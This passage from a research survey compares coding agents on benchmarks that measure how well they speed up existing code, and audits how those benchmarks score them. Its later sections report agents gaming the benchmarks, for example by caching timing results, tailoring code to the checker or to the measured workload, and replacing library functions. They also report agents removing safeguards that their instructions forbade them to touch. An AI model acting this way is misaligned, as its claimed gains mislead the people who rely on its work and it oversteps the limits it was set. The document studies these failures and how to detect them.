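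To limit the effect, the benchmark treats any ratio below 0.001 as 0.001. Even so, an agent that matched the expert on 497 tasks and scored 0.001 on the last one would score only 0.33 overall. An overall score of 0.2 therefore does not mean that the agent's typical patch achieves a fifth of the expert's speedup.

### GSO scores from May 2025 to July 2026

Shetty and colleagues tested six models in May 2025, and none solved 5% of the tasks. GPT-4o solved none. The best model, Claude Sonnet 4, wrote correct patches about 70% of the time, so its main problem was speed. In the summer update from GSO (2025), OpenAI's o3 ranked first, ahead of GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4, which both solved about 7%. In the winter update, Claude Opus 4.5 was the first model to reach 25%.

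By July 2026 the top score was 44.1%, according to Stanford's AIMS Lab, which compiles its figures from GSO's official run records.

| Model | GSO tasks solved in one attempt |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 44.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (high reasoning effort) | 42.4% |
| GPT-5.5 (extra-high reasoning effort) | 40.2% |
| GPT-5.4 (extra-high reasoning effort) | 34.8% |
| GPT-5.2 | 32.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 27.8% |
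| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 24.5% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 18.6% |
| GPT-5 | 7.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 4.2% |

These shares leave out tasks with no recorded outcome. If those count as failures, Opus 4.5 solved about 26% of the 102 tasks and Opus 4.6 about 41%. With so few tasks, a score near 40% has a margin of error of almost ten points either way, so the order of the top three could easily be due to chance. The rise from 4% to over 40% in about a year is far too large to be due to chance.

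Some of the rise comes from letting models reason for longer. GPT-5.4 solved 25.7% at its high reasoning setting and 34.8% at extra-high. Some may also come from patches that exploit the benchmark, which the GSO leaderboard penalises in a separate "hack-adjusted" score (see the next section). The AIMS Lab's list stops at Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, so it does not cover GPT-6 Astra or the Claude Fable models.

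### Beating the expert on half the tasks with a ratio of 0.15

Ma and colleagues tested 15 models on SWE-fficiency, using OpenHands and one attempt per task. Claude Opus 4.5 had the highest speedup ratio, 0.225. The table lists seven of the models.

| Model | Speedup ratio | Failed the tests | Faster than the original but not the expert | Faster than the expert |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.225 | 9% | 47% | 43% |
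| GPT-5 | 0.157 | 18% | 32% | 46% |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.148 | 11% | 34% | 52% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.116 | 19% | 44% | 33% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.102 | 14% | 36% | 47% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 0.039 | 45% | 30% | 13% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.024 | 35% | 33% | 21% |

GPT-5.2 wrote faster code than the expert on 52% of the tasks, but its ratio is only 0.148 because the harmonic mean gives so much weight to the tasks where it fell far behind. Opus 4.5 beat the expert less often but had a better ratio, which suggests that it fell behind by less. Ma and colleagues summarise the results as agents reaching less than 0.23× the expert's speedup. This describes the score accurately, but a reader could easily take it to mean that agents' code is nearly always slower than the expert's.

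The paper's text also says that only three models won more than a quarter of the tasks, but its table shows seven. The text was probably written before the newer models were added to the table.

Agents matched the experts where the workload was short or the expert's speedup was small, but fell behind on long workloads and large speedups. The length of the expert's patch made little difference. Skill at fixing bugs did not carry over to speeding up code. GPT-5 Mini solved 62.6% of SWE-bench Verified but had a speedup ratio of 0.039.

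The best ratio has since gone up. In June 2026, the *SWE-fficiency* page on LLM Stats, a site that collects benchmark results, listed the Chinese model MiniMax M3 at 0.348. It was the only model on the page, so the figure is a poor guide to how the leading models of late 2026 would score.

### SWE-Perf in 2025

In SWE-Perf's July 2025 scores, the expert patches cut running time by 10.85% on average, a speedup of about 1.12×. The best agent, Claude 3.7 Sonnet in OpenHands, cut it by 2.26%. The same model cut it by only 0.41% in Agentless, a harness that takes the model through a fixed series of steps instead of an open-ended loop.

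He and colleagues also gave ten models the exact files and functions that the expert had changed. These models saved between 0.41% and 1.76%. Knowing where to look was evidently not enough, but the models had only one attempt and could not run the code, so their scores are weak evidence of what an agent could do with the same information. Many patches were incorrect. DeepSeek-V3 produced correct patches on 43% of tasks, and Gemini 2.5 Pro, the most reliable model, did so on 84%.

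The OpenHands agent outperformed the experts by 0.4 percentage points on one project, the machine-learning library scikit-learn. It fell furthest behind them on tasks with many target functions. The 2026 conference summary of *SWE-Perf* still describes AI coding systems as far from matching expert developers, but it gives no scores for newer models.

### Memory and varied inputs

A patch that is fast on one workload may be slow on another, or may save time by using far more memory. *SWE-Opt* (Sarıkayak, Ghonim and colleagues, June 2026) was designed to measure both problems. It uses 102 optimisations from pandas, scikit-learn and xarray that the projects' developers had labelled as performance work. The researchers wrote tests for each one that run the code over a range of input sizes and settings.

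They measured running time, peak memory, and average memory over the whole run. If a program uses 1 gigabyte for one second and 0.1 gigabytes for the next nine, its peak is 1 gigabyte and its average is 0.19 gigabytes. To separate real effects from noise, they repeated each measurement in fresh copies of the environment until its average was stable, and counted a change only if it was at least twice as large as the noise.

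The agents worked in the OpenCode harness, with up to 50 steps. The task description named the function to improve and the relevant inputs, but the agents never saw the performance tests. The table gives the share of tasks with correct code and the shares with a detectable change in each measure.

| | Correct | Running time | Peak memory | Average memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 85.3% | 14.7% | none | 1.0% |
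| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 84.3% | 14.7% | 2.0% | 2.9% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash | 94.1% | 17.6% | none | 1.0% |
| Expert patches | – | 93.1% | 70.6% | 55.9% |

The agents' figures may even overstate their success, because a detectable change can be a slowdown. GPT-5.2's detectable changes averaged 0.69×, a slowdown, when it worked without tools and wrote each patch in a single attempt. As an agent, it averaged 1.18×. Claude Sonnet 4.6 averaged 25.29× as an agent, but a few extreme cases account for that average.

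One of these cases, a calculation over a sliding window of data, shows why it helps to test varied inputs. In the single-attempt trials, Sonnet's patch made the calculation about 100 times as fast on the largest inputs but sped it up much less on small ones. A benchmark with one small workload would have missed most of the improvement.

GPT-5.2 made the code measurably faster on 86% of the tasks in SWE-fficiency, but detectably changed the running time on 14.7% of those in SWE-Opt. A likely reason is that agents in SWE-fficiency can run the script that determines their score and keep editing until the code gets faster. SWE-Opt also has a stricter rule for what counts as a change, allows half as many steps and uses a different harness, but nobody has measured how much each difference contributes to the gap. The choice of projects is a less likely explanation, because the two benchmarks have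 three in common.

### Java projects, with and without a hint

In *An Experimental Study of Real-Life LLM-Proposed Performance Improvements*, Yi, Gay and Leitner (2025) varied the information given to the models. They collected 65 past optimisations from four Java projects that have to handle large amounts of data quickly, including the messaging system Kafka and the database engine Presto. OpenAI's o4-mini and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro tried each task three times under four prompts. The basic prompt contained the source code, the unit tests and a request to make the code faster. The others added a description of the performance problem, the benchmark that would measure the result, or both. The models could correct a patch a few times if it failed to compile or broke a test, but they did not work as agents.

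Of the patches, 62% compiled and passed the tests. Of the working patches that the researchers could time, 64% made the code more than 5% faster, 31% made little difference and 5% made it slower. The developers' patches were better than those from every combination of model and prompt, by a statistically significant margin.

The hints strongly affected how often a model found a big improvement. The table shows the share of working patches with a speedup of more than 1.5×. The developers achieved such a speedup on 63% of the tasks for which at least one model produced a working patch.

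| Prompt | o4-mini | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| No hint | 20% | 22% |
| Description of the problem | 36% | 39% |
| Benchmark code | 25% | 31% |
| Both | 34% | 46% |

In one Presto task, the developer made the benchmark run 145,169 times as fast by letting the program skip a slow calculation when its result could not matter. With no hint or only one of the two hints, o4-mini and Gemini achieved speedups of just 1.01× to 1.04×. With both hints, o4-mini reached 103,640× and Gemini 117,654×. The models could write the improvement but rarely found it unprompted. All the benchmarks in this section supply some kind of hint, so the models would probably score lower if they had to find the problem themselves.

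Models sometimes beat the developers by a wide margin. In a Kafka task, the developer had split one lock into several so that parts of the program would wait less for each other, which gave a speedup of 1.28×. Gemini rewrote the code so that in some cases it needed no lock, and achieved a speedup of 8.81×.

The comparison somewhat favours the developers. Where a task had several benchmarks, Yi and colleagues scored every patch on the one where the developer's patch had done best. The models also date from spring 2025, before most of the rise in GSO scores.

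### Tasks that take up to 20 hours

Epoch AI's *FrontierSWE (v2)* describes the September 2026 version of the newest benchmark that includes performance work. The benchmark has 34 tasks in performance engineering, software implementation, scientific computing, visual reasoning and AI research. Agents have up to 20 hours for each task, compared with three in GSO and SWE-fficiency, and receive a score between 0 and 100%. Every model runs at its maximum reasoning effort and attempts each task five times. The main score is the average over all attempts. The leaderboard also reports the best and worst attempts and a separate score for performance tasks.

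The company Prime Intellect helped build a task for the original FrontierSWE in which the agent has to speed up a language model inside an inference engine, the software that runs a trained model and produces its output. Agents spent an average of 11 hours on each task in that first version and solved almost none of them.

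## Checks on the project speed benchmarks

In July 2026, Chen and colleagues published an audit of GSO, SWE-Perf and SWE-fficiency. It examined whether the benchmarks meet two conditions needed for their results to be useful: the expert patches used for comparison must really make the programs faster, and readers must be able to tell what kind of work earned a single score.

### Re-running the expert patches

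The researchers rented four types of Google Cloud machine, two with Intel processors and two with AMD, that Google had introduced between 2019 and 2025. All four had the same number of processor cores and the same amount of memory. The researchers ran each of the 740 expert patches three times on each type. They then checked whether the patch was faster than the original code and whether it still met the rule that the benchmark's builders had used to admit the task.

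GSO requires a speedup of at least 1.2× on every test script in a task, or 1.1× for some tasks with few scripts. SWE-Perf requires a reliable gain of more than 5%, and SWE-fficiency requires a gain of more than twice the standard deviation of the timings.

| Number of tasks | GSO | SWE-Perf | SWE-fficiency |
|---|---|---|---|
| In the benchmark | 102 | 140 | 498 |
| Expert patch ran and gave a usable score every time | 98 | 138 | 498 |
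| Expert patch was faster than the original every time | 91 | 48 | 470 |
| Expert patch met the benchmark's own rule every time | 39 | 11 | 411 |

Requiring a patch to pass all 12 runs is strict, since one that meets the rule in 95% of runs has only a 54% chance of meeting it in all 12. GSO's rule is especially strict because every script has to reach the threshold in every run, so a task with ten scripts has 120 chances to fail. Some of the 63 GSO tasks that fell short are still useful, because on most of them the expert's version was faster than the original in every run, and Opt@1 compares the agent's speed with the expert's, not with the 1.2× threshold.

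SWE-fficiency did best, with 83% of its tasks meeting the rule throughout. Ma and colleagues, who built it, had reported that speedup ratios varied by less than 0.5% when they repeated their measurements, and concluded that differences between agents' scores reflect ability and not measurement noise. But they used only one type of machine and re-measured the same patches instead of having the agents try again, so some of the differences could still be due to luck.

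### Why SWE-Perf did worst

SWE-Perf's result comes from tiny gains, not from unusually noisy timings. Its median expert patch cut running time by only 0.03%, compared with 54% in GSO and 56% in SWE-fficiency. SWE-Perf's measurements typically varied by 1.41 percentage points across the 12 runs, which is less than in GSO (3.81) or SWE-fficiency (2.41) but more than 40 times its median gain. An expert patch could therefore easily look slower than the original code in one run and faster in the next.

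The comparison puts SWE-Perf at a slight disadvantage because its 0.03% is the benchmark's own score, which includes an allowance for noise, while the other two figures are plain changes in running time. A patch with a small but real gain can score close to zero on SWE-Perf's scale. Even so, each of these tasks had scored above 5% on that scale when He and colleagues selected it.

Chen and colleagues suspect the short unit tests are to blame, and Sarıkayak and colleagues make the same criticism. The selection process probably contributed too, because He and colleagues picked their 140 tasks from thousands of candidates by measured gain. Some of those tasks will have passed by luck, and their gains will shrink when measured again. Le and colleagues found a similar problem when they re-measured short-program tests, where many supposedly faster solutions showed no measurable advantage.

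SWE-Perf's 2025 scores are weak evidence of a gap between agents and experts, because for most of the tasks the expert's code was not reliably faster than the original on other machines.

A benchmark can be incomplete even if its expert patches are stable. Sarıkayak and colleagues point out that GSO combines the results for different inputs into one number, so a gain on large inputs can hide a slowdown on small ones.

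### How one bad task can sink a score

SWE-fficiency's overall score is the harmonic mean of an agent's speedup ratios. Suppose an agent has ratios of 1.2, 1.1, 1.0, 0.9 and 0.001 on five tasks. The median is 1.0, so on the typical task the agent's code is exactly as fast as the expert's. The harmonic mean is

5 / (1/1.2 + 1/1.1 + 1/1.0 + 1/0.9 + 1/0.001) = 5 / 1003.85 ≈ 0.005

The last task contributes 1,000 of the 1,003.85 in the denominator. If ratios below 0.5 are raised to 0.5, that task contributes only 2, and the harmonic mean becomes 5 / 5.85, or about 0.85.

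An agent that matches the expert on a task adds 1 to the denominator. If it beats the expert, it adds between 0 and 1, so even beating the expert by a wide margin on one task cannot make up for a very low ratio on another.

A patch that fails the tests counts as unchanged code, so even an ordinary failure can produce a very low ratio. A failed patch adds 2 to the denominator if the expert made the program twice as fast, and 500 if the expert made it 500 times as fast. One expert patch in the benchmark has a speedup of about 249,000×. *PerfAgent* criticises the formula for this reason and instead reports the share of tasks on which an agent matches the expert.

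Chen and colleagues rescored eight public submissions using a minimum ratio of 0.5 instead of the official 0.001. Each submission combines the OpenHands harness with one model.

| Model | Official score | Score with a minimum ratio of 0.5 | Median ratio | Tasks on which it beat the expert |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.155 | 0.952 | 1.006 | 258 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.148 | 0.944 | 1.004 | 259 |
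| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.225 | 0.904 | 0.986 | 212 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.102 | 0.888 | 0.993 | 235 |
| GPT-5 | 0.157 | 0.867 | 0.950 | 228 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.106 | 0.818 | 0.919 | 185 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.116 | 0.767 | 0.858 | 164 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.031 | 0.613 | 0.497 | 38 |

Claude Opus 4.6 officially scored 0.155, but its median ratio was 1.006, so its code was at least slightly faster than the expert's on half of the tasks. In each of the eight submissions, the ten worst of the 498 tasks accounted for 58.5% to 82.8% of the score's denominator. For Claude Opus 4.5, a single task with a ratio of 0.00134 accounted for a third of the denominator. Without that task, its score would have been about 0.34 instead of 0.225.

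Ma and colleagues also relied on Opus 4.5's score when they stated that agents achieve less than 0.23× the expert's speedup. On a typical task, though, Opus 4.5 nearly matched the expert, with a median ratio of 0.986. By spring 2026, the best agents matched or beat the expert on roughly half of the SWE-fficiency tasks and fell very far short on a few.

The median, however, ignores how bad the worst results are. In the five-task example, if the expert's version of each program takes one second, running all five takes 5 seconds with the expert's code and nearly 17 minutes with the agent's. The harmonic mean follows total running time, so it matters to anyone who has to run all five. Ma and colleagues also chose it because it is a standard way to average speedups and because the speedup ratio can keep rising after agents overtake the experts.

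Chen and colleagues accept that a benchmark may reasonably punish severe failures, but they object that a reader cannot tell from the score whether an agent was mediocre on hundreds of tasks or failed badly on ten. They use a minimum of 0.5 to see how much the choice matters, and do not propose it as the correct value. Another, practical reason for a milder penalty is that a project's maintainers would normally reject a patch that fails their tests, so users would keep the old program. They would miss a large speedup, but their program would not get slower.

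The choice of formula also affects which agent ranks first. With the higher minimum, six of the eight submissions changed places, and Opus 4.5 dropped from first to third. GPT-5 ranked second of the eight on SWE-fficiency but seventh on GSO. The two benchmarks ranked 9 of the 28 pairs of submissions in opposite orders. When the researchers applied GSO's pass-or-fail rule to the SWE-fficiency results, that number fell to 6, so scoring accounts for only part of the difference. The rest presumably comes from the tasks, the hidden scripts in GSO, and chance.

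### Ten agents together and one agent alone

Some harnesses let several agents work on the same problem, so the audit also counted the tasks that no public submission had solved. The researchers looked at ten submissions for each of the 450 GSO and SWE-fficiency tasks whose expert patches had met their rule in every run. At least one of the ten matched or beat the expert on 384 tasks, or 85%. Every task had at least one correct patch, and all but one had a correct patch that was faster than the original code.

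No single agent in the audit came near 85%. GPT-5.2, which had the most wins on SWE-fficiency, beat the expert on 52% of the tasks. On GSO, the best single submission in the July 2026 list from Stanford's AIMS Lab solved 44%. The 85% figure comes from picking the best agent for each task after the results are known. If ten agents each matched the expert on a random 17% of the tasks, together they would cover about 84%. Real agents tend to succeed on the same easy tasks, which lowers the combined total, but it can still be far above any single agent's score.

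The same thing happens when one model makes several attempts. In the 2025 tests by Shetty and colleagues, success on GSO rose from under 5% with one attempt to about 15% with the best of ten. *PerfAgent* reports more recent results for GPT-5.1 in OpenHands. On 100 tasks from SWE-fficiency, the model matched the expert on 27% with one attempt and on 71% with the best of five. On GSO, its rate rose only from 20.6% to 26.5%.

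The researchers picked the best of the five patches using the benchmarks' grading results, which an agent does not have while it is working. A developer with several patches could time them all, but would still have to find out which ones break something that the available tests do not cover. The 85% figure is therefore evidence that models can solve most of these tasks, but it does not show that a developer who gives a model one of them will get a patch as good as the expert's.

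On the 66 tasks where no submission matched the expert, the best patch was usually close. The median best patch reached 85.3% of the expert's speedup on the nine GSO tasks and 87.9% on the 57 SWE-fficiency tasks. At those medians, matching the expert would take a further speedup of about 1.17× on GSO and 1.14× on SWE-fficiency. However, the best patch reached only 10% to 50% of the expert's speedup on eight SWE-fficiency tasks, and less than 10% on one more.

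These figures describe only the best patch for each task. Of the 660 attempts at the 66 tasks, 160 failed the tests or other checks, 3 did not finish, and 46 were correct but no faster than the original.

Chen and colleagues also had GPT-5.5 classify the expert patch and the best public agent patch for each task by type of optimisation, such as a better algorithm or lower memory use. The types matched on 32 of the 66 tasks. On those tasks, the agent patches reached a median of 89.8% of the expert's speedup, compared with 81.1% on the other tasks, but half of them still fell short of 90%. The researchers conclude that agents often find a useful idea but do not develop it far enough. However, the categories are broad, and two patches that both count as a better algorithm may have little else in common.

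The audit's data end on 30 April 2026, so newer models may have solved some of the 66 tasks. A benchmark becomes less able to distinguish between agents as they solve more of its tasks, so future versions may need faster reference patches than the ones human developers wrote.

### Corrections for benchmark gaming

All of these scores are reliable only if high speedups come from real improvements rather than benchmark gaming, such as interfering with the test environment. Shetty and Jain (2025), who helped build GSO, developed an automatic detector for gaming. It gives GPT-5 the tests, the expert patch, the agent's patch and a written definition of gaming, then takes the majority of several verdicts.

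By this measure, recent models in November 2025 gamed the benchmark in an average of 30% of their attempts. GSO's correctness tests caught many of these attempts, but 18% of all attempts were gaming and still passed. The requirement to reach 95% of the expert's speed filtered out most of the rest, because crude tricks rarely produce a large enough speedup on every script. Only 1% to 5% of attempts were gaming and passed both checks.

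Because the scores are low, a few points matter a great deal. OpenAI's o3 fell from second to sixth place after the correction. GSO now publishes adjusted scores alongside the ordinary ones. Shetty and Jain tuned the detector by checking hundreds of flagged patches by hand. This helps prevent false accusations, but it can't be used to estimate how many cases the detector missed.

*PerfAgent* combined this detector with the one built into SWE-fficiency, which alone had missed common forms of gaming. The table shows the share of tasks on which the agent matched the expert, before and after the correction. The SWE-fficiency rows cover the 100-task sample.

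| Benchmark and agent | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| GSO, GPT-5.1 in OpenHands | 20.6% | 19.6% |
| GSO, GPT-5.1 with profiler and test feedback | 44.1% | 39.2% |
| GSO, Kimi K2 in OpenHands | 9.8% | 3.9% |
| SWE-fficiency, GPT-5.1 in OpenHands | 27% | 26% |
| SWE-fficiency, GPT-5.1 with repeated timing feedback | 62% | 44% |

The largest correction, 18 points, was for an agent that received its timings after each attempt and could try again. Most of the flagged patches stored results from one timing run and reused them in the next. The researchers then changed the feedback script to time only the first run. The uncorrected score fell from 62% to 49%, but the corrected score barely changed, from 44% to 46%. The agent was about as good at real optimisation as before, and most of the drop in the uncorrected score came from gaming that no longer worked.

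SWE-fficiency's official results, including the median ratios near 1, may also be somewhat too high because its own detector misses some cases of gaming. The correction for GPT-5.1 in OpenHands was only one point, so gaming is unlikely to explain most of the strong results.

Cui, Ma and colleagues (July 2026) added a human reviewer to the automatic checks in *PERFOPT-Bench*. The benchmark has 12 C programs that work correctly but are slow by design. The researchers tested seven combinations of model and harness, with one attempt per task. After hidden correctness tests and an automatic screen for suspicious results, an expert in performance engineering examined the agents' code and logs.

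The review found gaming in seven of the 84 combinations of agent and task, with recorded speedups that included 107.9×, 110× and 492.8×. The researchers discarded these results, added explicit rules against gaming to the task descriptions and ran the agents again. Six of the seven then achieved speedups between 1.0× and 13.1×, and the seventh produced no valid result. The difference cannot be attributed to gaming alone, because the agents made new attempts under different instructions. But a few false results of this size can distort an average. If one of 12 speedups is recorded as 500× instead of 10×, the geometric mean rises by almost 40%.

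The corrected results still varied widely. No combination of model and harness was fastest on more than four of the 12 tasks. On a text-processing task, Claude Opus 4.7 achieved a speedup of 23.5× in the OpenCode harness and 1.04× in Anthropic's Claude Code. The model made only one attempt in each harness, so the difference could be due to the harness or to chance.

Gaming a benchmark is sometimes hard to distinguish from good engineering. A developer whose program handles only one kind of input may sensibly tune it for that input. Ma and colleagues cite an accepted change to NumPy that speeds up work on small arrays but slightly slows work on large ones. Cui and colleagues propose counting a speedup only if it would hold on different but equivalent inputs.

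They found gaming most often in runs by GPT-5.5, once in a run by Kimi K2.6, and none in the GLM-5.1 and DeepSeek-V4 Pro runs they examined. A single expert judged the suspicious cases. The review concentrated on unusually large speedups, so it could have missed gaming that produced a believable 3× speedup.

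## How agents go wrong when they optimise existing code

A benchmark score shows how far an agent fell short of the expert, but not why. To find the reasons, several research groups have compared agents' patches with the experts' and read the step-by-step logs of the agents' work. The most detailed of these studies cover models from 2024 and 2025. Studies of 2026 models have found some of the same failures, though partly on other kinds of software.

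### Looking in the wrong place

Ma and colleagues measured how often agents on SWE-fficiency improved the same functions as the expert. They profiled each workload before and after each patch to find how much time the patch saved in each function. If the expert saves 6 seconds in one function and 2 in another, and the agent improves only the second, the agent has covered 25% of the expert's gain and missed the 75% that came from the first function.

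The table divides the expert's gain in this way for four models, one of them in two harnesses.

| Model and harness | In files the agent did not improve | In the right file but another function | In functions the agent improved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, OpenHands | 39% | 30% | 31% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, SWE-agent | 37% | 33% | 30% |
| GPT-5 Mini, OpenHands | 45% | 27% | 28% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, OpenHands | 45% | 28% | 27% |
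| DeepSeek V3.1, OpenHands | 48% | 27% | 25% |

Even in the best case, over 68% of the expert's gain came from functions the agent did not change. The figures cover only patches that passed the tests and made the program faster, so agents often missed the main opportunity even when they sped up the program. But all four models are from 2025 and had speedup ratios below 0.05, and they do not include GPT-5.2 or Claude Opus 4.5, which beat the expert much more often. The measure can also count a good solution as a miss, for example when an agent adds a cache in another file so that the program rarely calls the slow function.

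Agents go wrong partly because they use profilers poorly. According to *PerfAgent*, they often skip profiling or use Python's built-in profiler, cProfile, which records only the Python layer of a program. In one GSO task, which replaces text in NumPy arrays, 80% of the running time goes into C code that creates a separate object for every element. An agent that relies on cProfile cannot see the time spent in this C code, so it tends to edit the Python code above it.

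Models from 2026 still misjudge bottlenecks. In *Benchmarking Coding Agents for System-Level Performance Optimization*, Zhang, Guan and colleagues (2026) tested GLM-5.2, Qwen3.7-Max and DeepSeek-V4-Pro on seven applications made of microservices, small programs that call each other over a network. The researchers added known causes of slowness to the applications to create 65 tasks, and scored each agent by the percentage of the added delay it removed. The best combination of model and harness averaged 42.0%.

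Of the 1,755 runs, 982 scored zero. In 48.7% of these, the agent's code was correct and followed the rules but was no faster. The share was 67.6% for GLM-5.2, the model with the highest average score. Zhang and colleagues take this as a sign that agents have trouble finding bottlenecks, although in some of these runs the agent may have found the bottleneck and fixed it badly.

In one of their cases, an agent examined a bottleneck and dismissed it. The application had a lock around five cache reads, so only one request at a time could run them. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, working in Claude Code, merged seven other calls into one but left the lock in place. It wrote in its log, "The 5 individual gets are cheap." That is true for a single request, but under heavy traffic every request had to wait for the ones before it. The added defects had made the application 141 times slower, and after the agent's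 patch a request still took about six seconds. The agent had been allowed to run a script that simulates this traffic, but it judged the delay by reading the code.

An agent can make a mistake in some attempts at a task and not in others. On a hotel-booking application, Qwen3.7-Max scored 0, 0 and 75.3 in three attempts. In the two failed attempts, it attributed the slowness to frequent calls between services and did not fix a slow path to a shared database.

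### Stopping early

Ma and colleagues found that when agents fell short of the expert on SWE-fficiency, they typically stopped after 30 to 50 of the 100 actions allowed. The researchers suggest that agents settle for the first measurable speedup. But runs that beat the expert were even shorter, so a short run is not necessarily a failure, as some tasks have a good solution that is easy to find.

Allowing an agent more steps does not necessarily make it do more work. Shetty and colleagues let o4-mini and Claude 3.5 Sonnet take 200 steps or more on GSO tasks, but 75% of the runs ended before step 100. o4-mini spent most of its steps reading the codebase without settling on a change, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet made large edits after little exploration.

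GSO's winter update describes improvements in Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, which started trying changes earlier, considered more alternatives and were less likely to patch only the symptoms of a problem. It also notes that a longer run doesn't help if the agent spends the time on the wrong activities.

Cui and colleagues found that newer agents stop optimising while further speedups are still possible. They gave two tasks to GPT-5.5 in Codex and Claude Opus 4.7 in Claude Code. Each agent worked until it chose to stop and wrote a summary of what it had tried. A fresh session then continued from the edited code and the summary, sometimes with the same agent and sometimes with the other. The second session produced a faster program in all eight trials, by a factor of 1.02 to 2.48. In one trial, Opus 4.7 raised its own speedup from 9.6× to 17.1×.

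The smallest of these gains could be noise, since the researchers ran each trial only once. They also did not compare the second session with a single longer one, so it is unclear whether the summary or the fresh start helped. This matters less for the question of early stopping, because the larger gains show that a much faster version was still achievable when the first session ended.

### Adding a special case

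Agents often add a shortcut for convenient inputs and leave the slow general method in place. Ma and colleagues give the example of pandas task 50524, in which the program compares the values in a column of data. Each comparison can result in true, false or missing. Pandas stores the results in two arrays, one for the true-or-false values and one, called a mask, that marks which results are missing.

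The comparison itself runs in Arrow, a library with fast compiled code for columns of data. The slow part comes afterwards, when pandas converts Arrow's result to a NumPy array. An ordinary NumPy array of true-or-false values has no way to represent a missing one. If any are missing, the conversion therefore produces an array of general Python objects, which takes much longer to create and process. In shortened form, the three versions are:

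```python
# Original
values = result.to_numpy()
return BooleanArray._from_sequence(values)

# Expert: 20.5× faster
if result.null_count > 0:
    values = pc.fill_null(result, False).to_numpy()
    mask = result.is_null().to_numpy()
else:
    values = result.to_numpy()
    mask = np.zeros(len(values), dtype=bool)
return BooleanArray(values, mask)

# Claude 3.7 Sonnet: 2.3× faster
if result.null_count == 0:
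    values = result.to_numpy().astype(bool)
    mask = np.zeros(len(result), dtype=bool)
else:
    values = result.to_numpy().astype(bool)
    mask = result.is_null().to_numpy()
return BooleanArray(values, mask)
```

The expert has Arrow replace each missing value with "false" before the conversion, so NumPy can use a compact array. The mask records which values were missing, so no information is lost. Claude 3.7 Sonnet added a fast path for data with no missing values. For other data, its code still converts the result without filling in the missing values, so it still creates the Python objects.

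The two patches do almost the same work when no values are missing, so the difference between 20.5× and 2.3× almost certainly comes from data with missing values, where the agent's special case does not apply. The agent's 2.3× speedup probably came from skipping the original code's last step, which rebuilt the values and the mask from the Python objects.

An agent's shortcut can also produce a larger speedup than an expert's optimisation. In one task from the plotting library matplotlib, the program rotates shapes. The expert replaced small matrix operations with direct arithmetic on individual numbers, for a speedup of 1.9×. Claude 3.7 Sonnet stored the matrix for the most recent angle and reused it when the next angle was the same, for a speedup of 2.4×. This counts as a win on the benchmark, but the stored matrix would never help a program that rotates every shape by a different angle.

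Shetty and colleagues classified nearly 30% of o4-mini's runs on GSO as attempts to get by with trivial changes. In one run, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the other model they studied, tried to speed up the image library Pillow by switching on compiler optimisation, which the project already used. In more than 60% of the failed runs, the agent edited at most 15% as many lines as the expert. Line counts exaggerate the difference somewhat, because some expert patches also include formatting or documentation changes.

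### Fitting the patch to the measured workload

Some patches are so closely tied to the benchmark's workload that they are useless or harmful elsewhere. In one GSO task, o4-mini left the code of pandas's slow date-formatting function unchanged, but added a wrapper that took the function's place when the library started. The wrapper quickly produced the default format for monthly dates, such as "2024-03", and passed every other request to the old function. Those other requests would return correct dates, but no faster than before. GSO's hidden scripts test other inputs, so narrow patches like this one usually fail.

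Other patches changed the program's results. Ma and colleagues saw agents alter groupby.apply, a pandas function that splits a table into groups and runs a user's function on each, so that it returned the table unchanged. Others replaced NumPy's arange function, which creates sequences of numbers, for all code in the running program. These patches made the workload faster but broke unrelated code that called the same functions.

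Agents can miss such damage because they test too little. *PerfAgent* lists narrow testing as one of the main failures on GSO and SWE-fficiency, along with missed bottlenecks and stopping early. The median SWE-fficiency task has 7,723 existing tests that cover the code the expert changed, and an agent may run only a few of them.

Newer models also game benchmarks, and Cui and colleagues found cases with GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.6. One agent studied how the benchmark checked the program, then rewrote the source code to suit that check. One of the rules the researchers added afterwards requires a dictionary lookup to return the stored value and forbids calculating it from the key. Calculating it works only if the test data follow a pattern.

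Zhang and colleagues also found that some agents sped up code by removing safeguards, such as checks on incoming data or the tracing that lets operators follow a request through the system. The instructions had forbidden this. Qwen3.7-Max and DeepSeek-V4-Pro did it more often than GLM-5.2.

### Avoiding low-level languages

With ten attempts per task, o4-mini solved 21.4% of the GSO tasks in which the expert had changed only Python, but 4.0% of the others. When the expert had edited C and C++ files, o4-mini left them unchanged 40% of the time. Shetty and colleagues attribute 25% to 30% of failures to agents working at the wrong level of the software.

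In one example, o4-mini had to speed up subtract.at, a NumPy function that subtracts values at chosen positions in an array. It looked through the C files that implement the function but then wrote a replacement in Python. Claude 3.5 Sonnet made the opposite mistake, editing C code in 9.2% of the cases where the expert had needed only Python. In one Pillow task, it miscalculated memory addresses, which crashed the program.

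*PerfAgent* found that GPT-5.1 in OpenHands still edited low-level code less often than the experts did, on 31% of GSO tasks compared with 59%. However, a Python solution is sometimes good enough.

*FORMULACODE* (Sehgal, Hou and colleagues, 2026) found the same weakness on a wider range of projects. The benchmark has 957 tasks from 70 scientific Python codebases. It measures each patch on an average of about 265 workloads written by the projects' developers, so a patch that helps one use of the code and hurts another gets a mixed result. Because of the cost, the researchers tested agents on only 108 of the tasks. They tested seven combinations of model and harness, using GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Qwen 3 Coder in two harnesses.

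They had a language model classify each expert patch by its main technique and then compared the speedups. A patch's advantage is the agent's speedup minus the expert's, so if the expert reaches 1.3× and the agent 1.1×, the advantage is −0.2. The table gives the range of advantages across the seven combinations for seven of the nine techniques with results.

| What the expert did | Worst agent | Best agent |
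|---|---|---|
| Moved work to lower-level code | −0.720 | −0.180 |
| Changed the data structure | −0.112 | +0.023 |
| Made small local improvements | −0.066 | +0.086 |
| Changed the algorithm | −0.064 | +0.015 |
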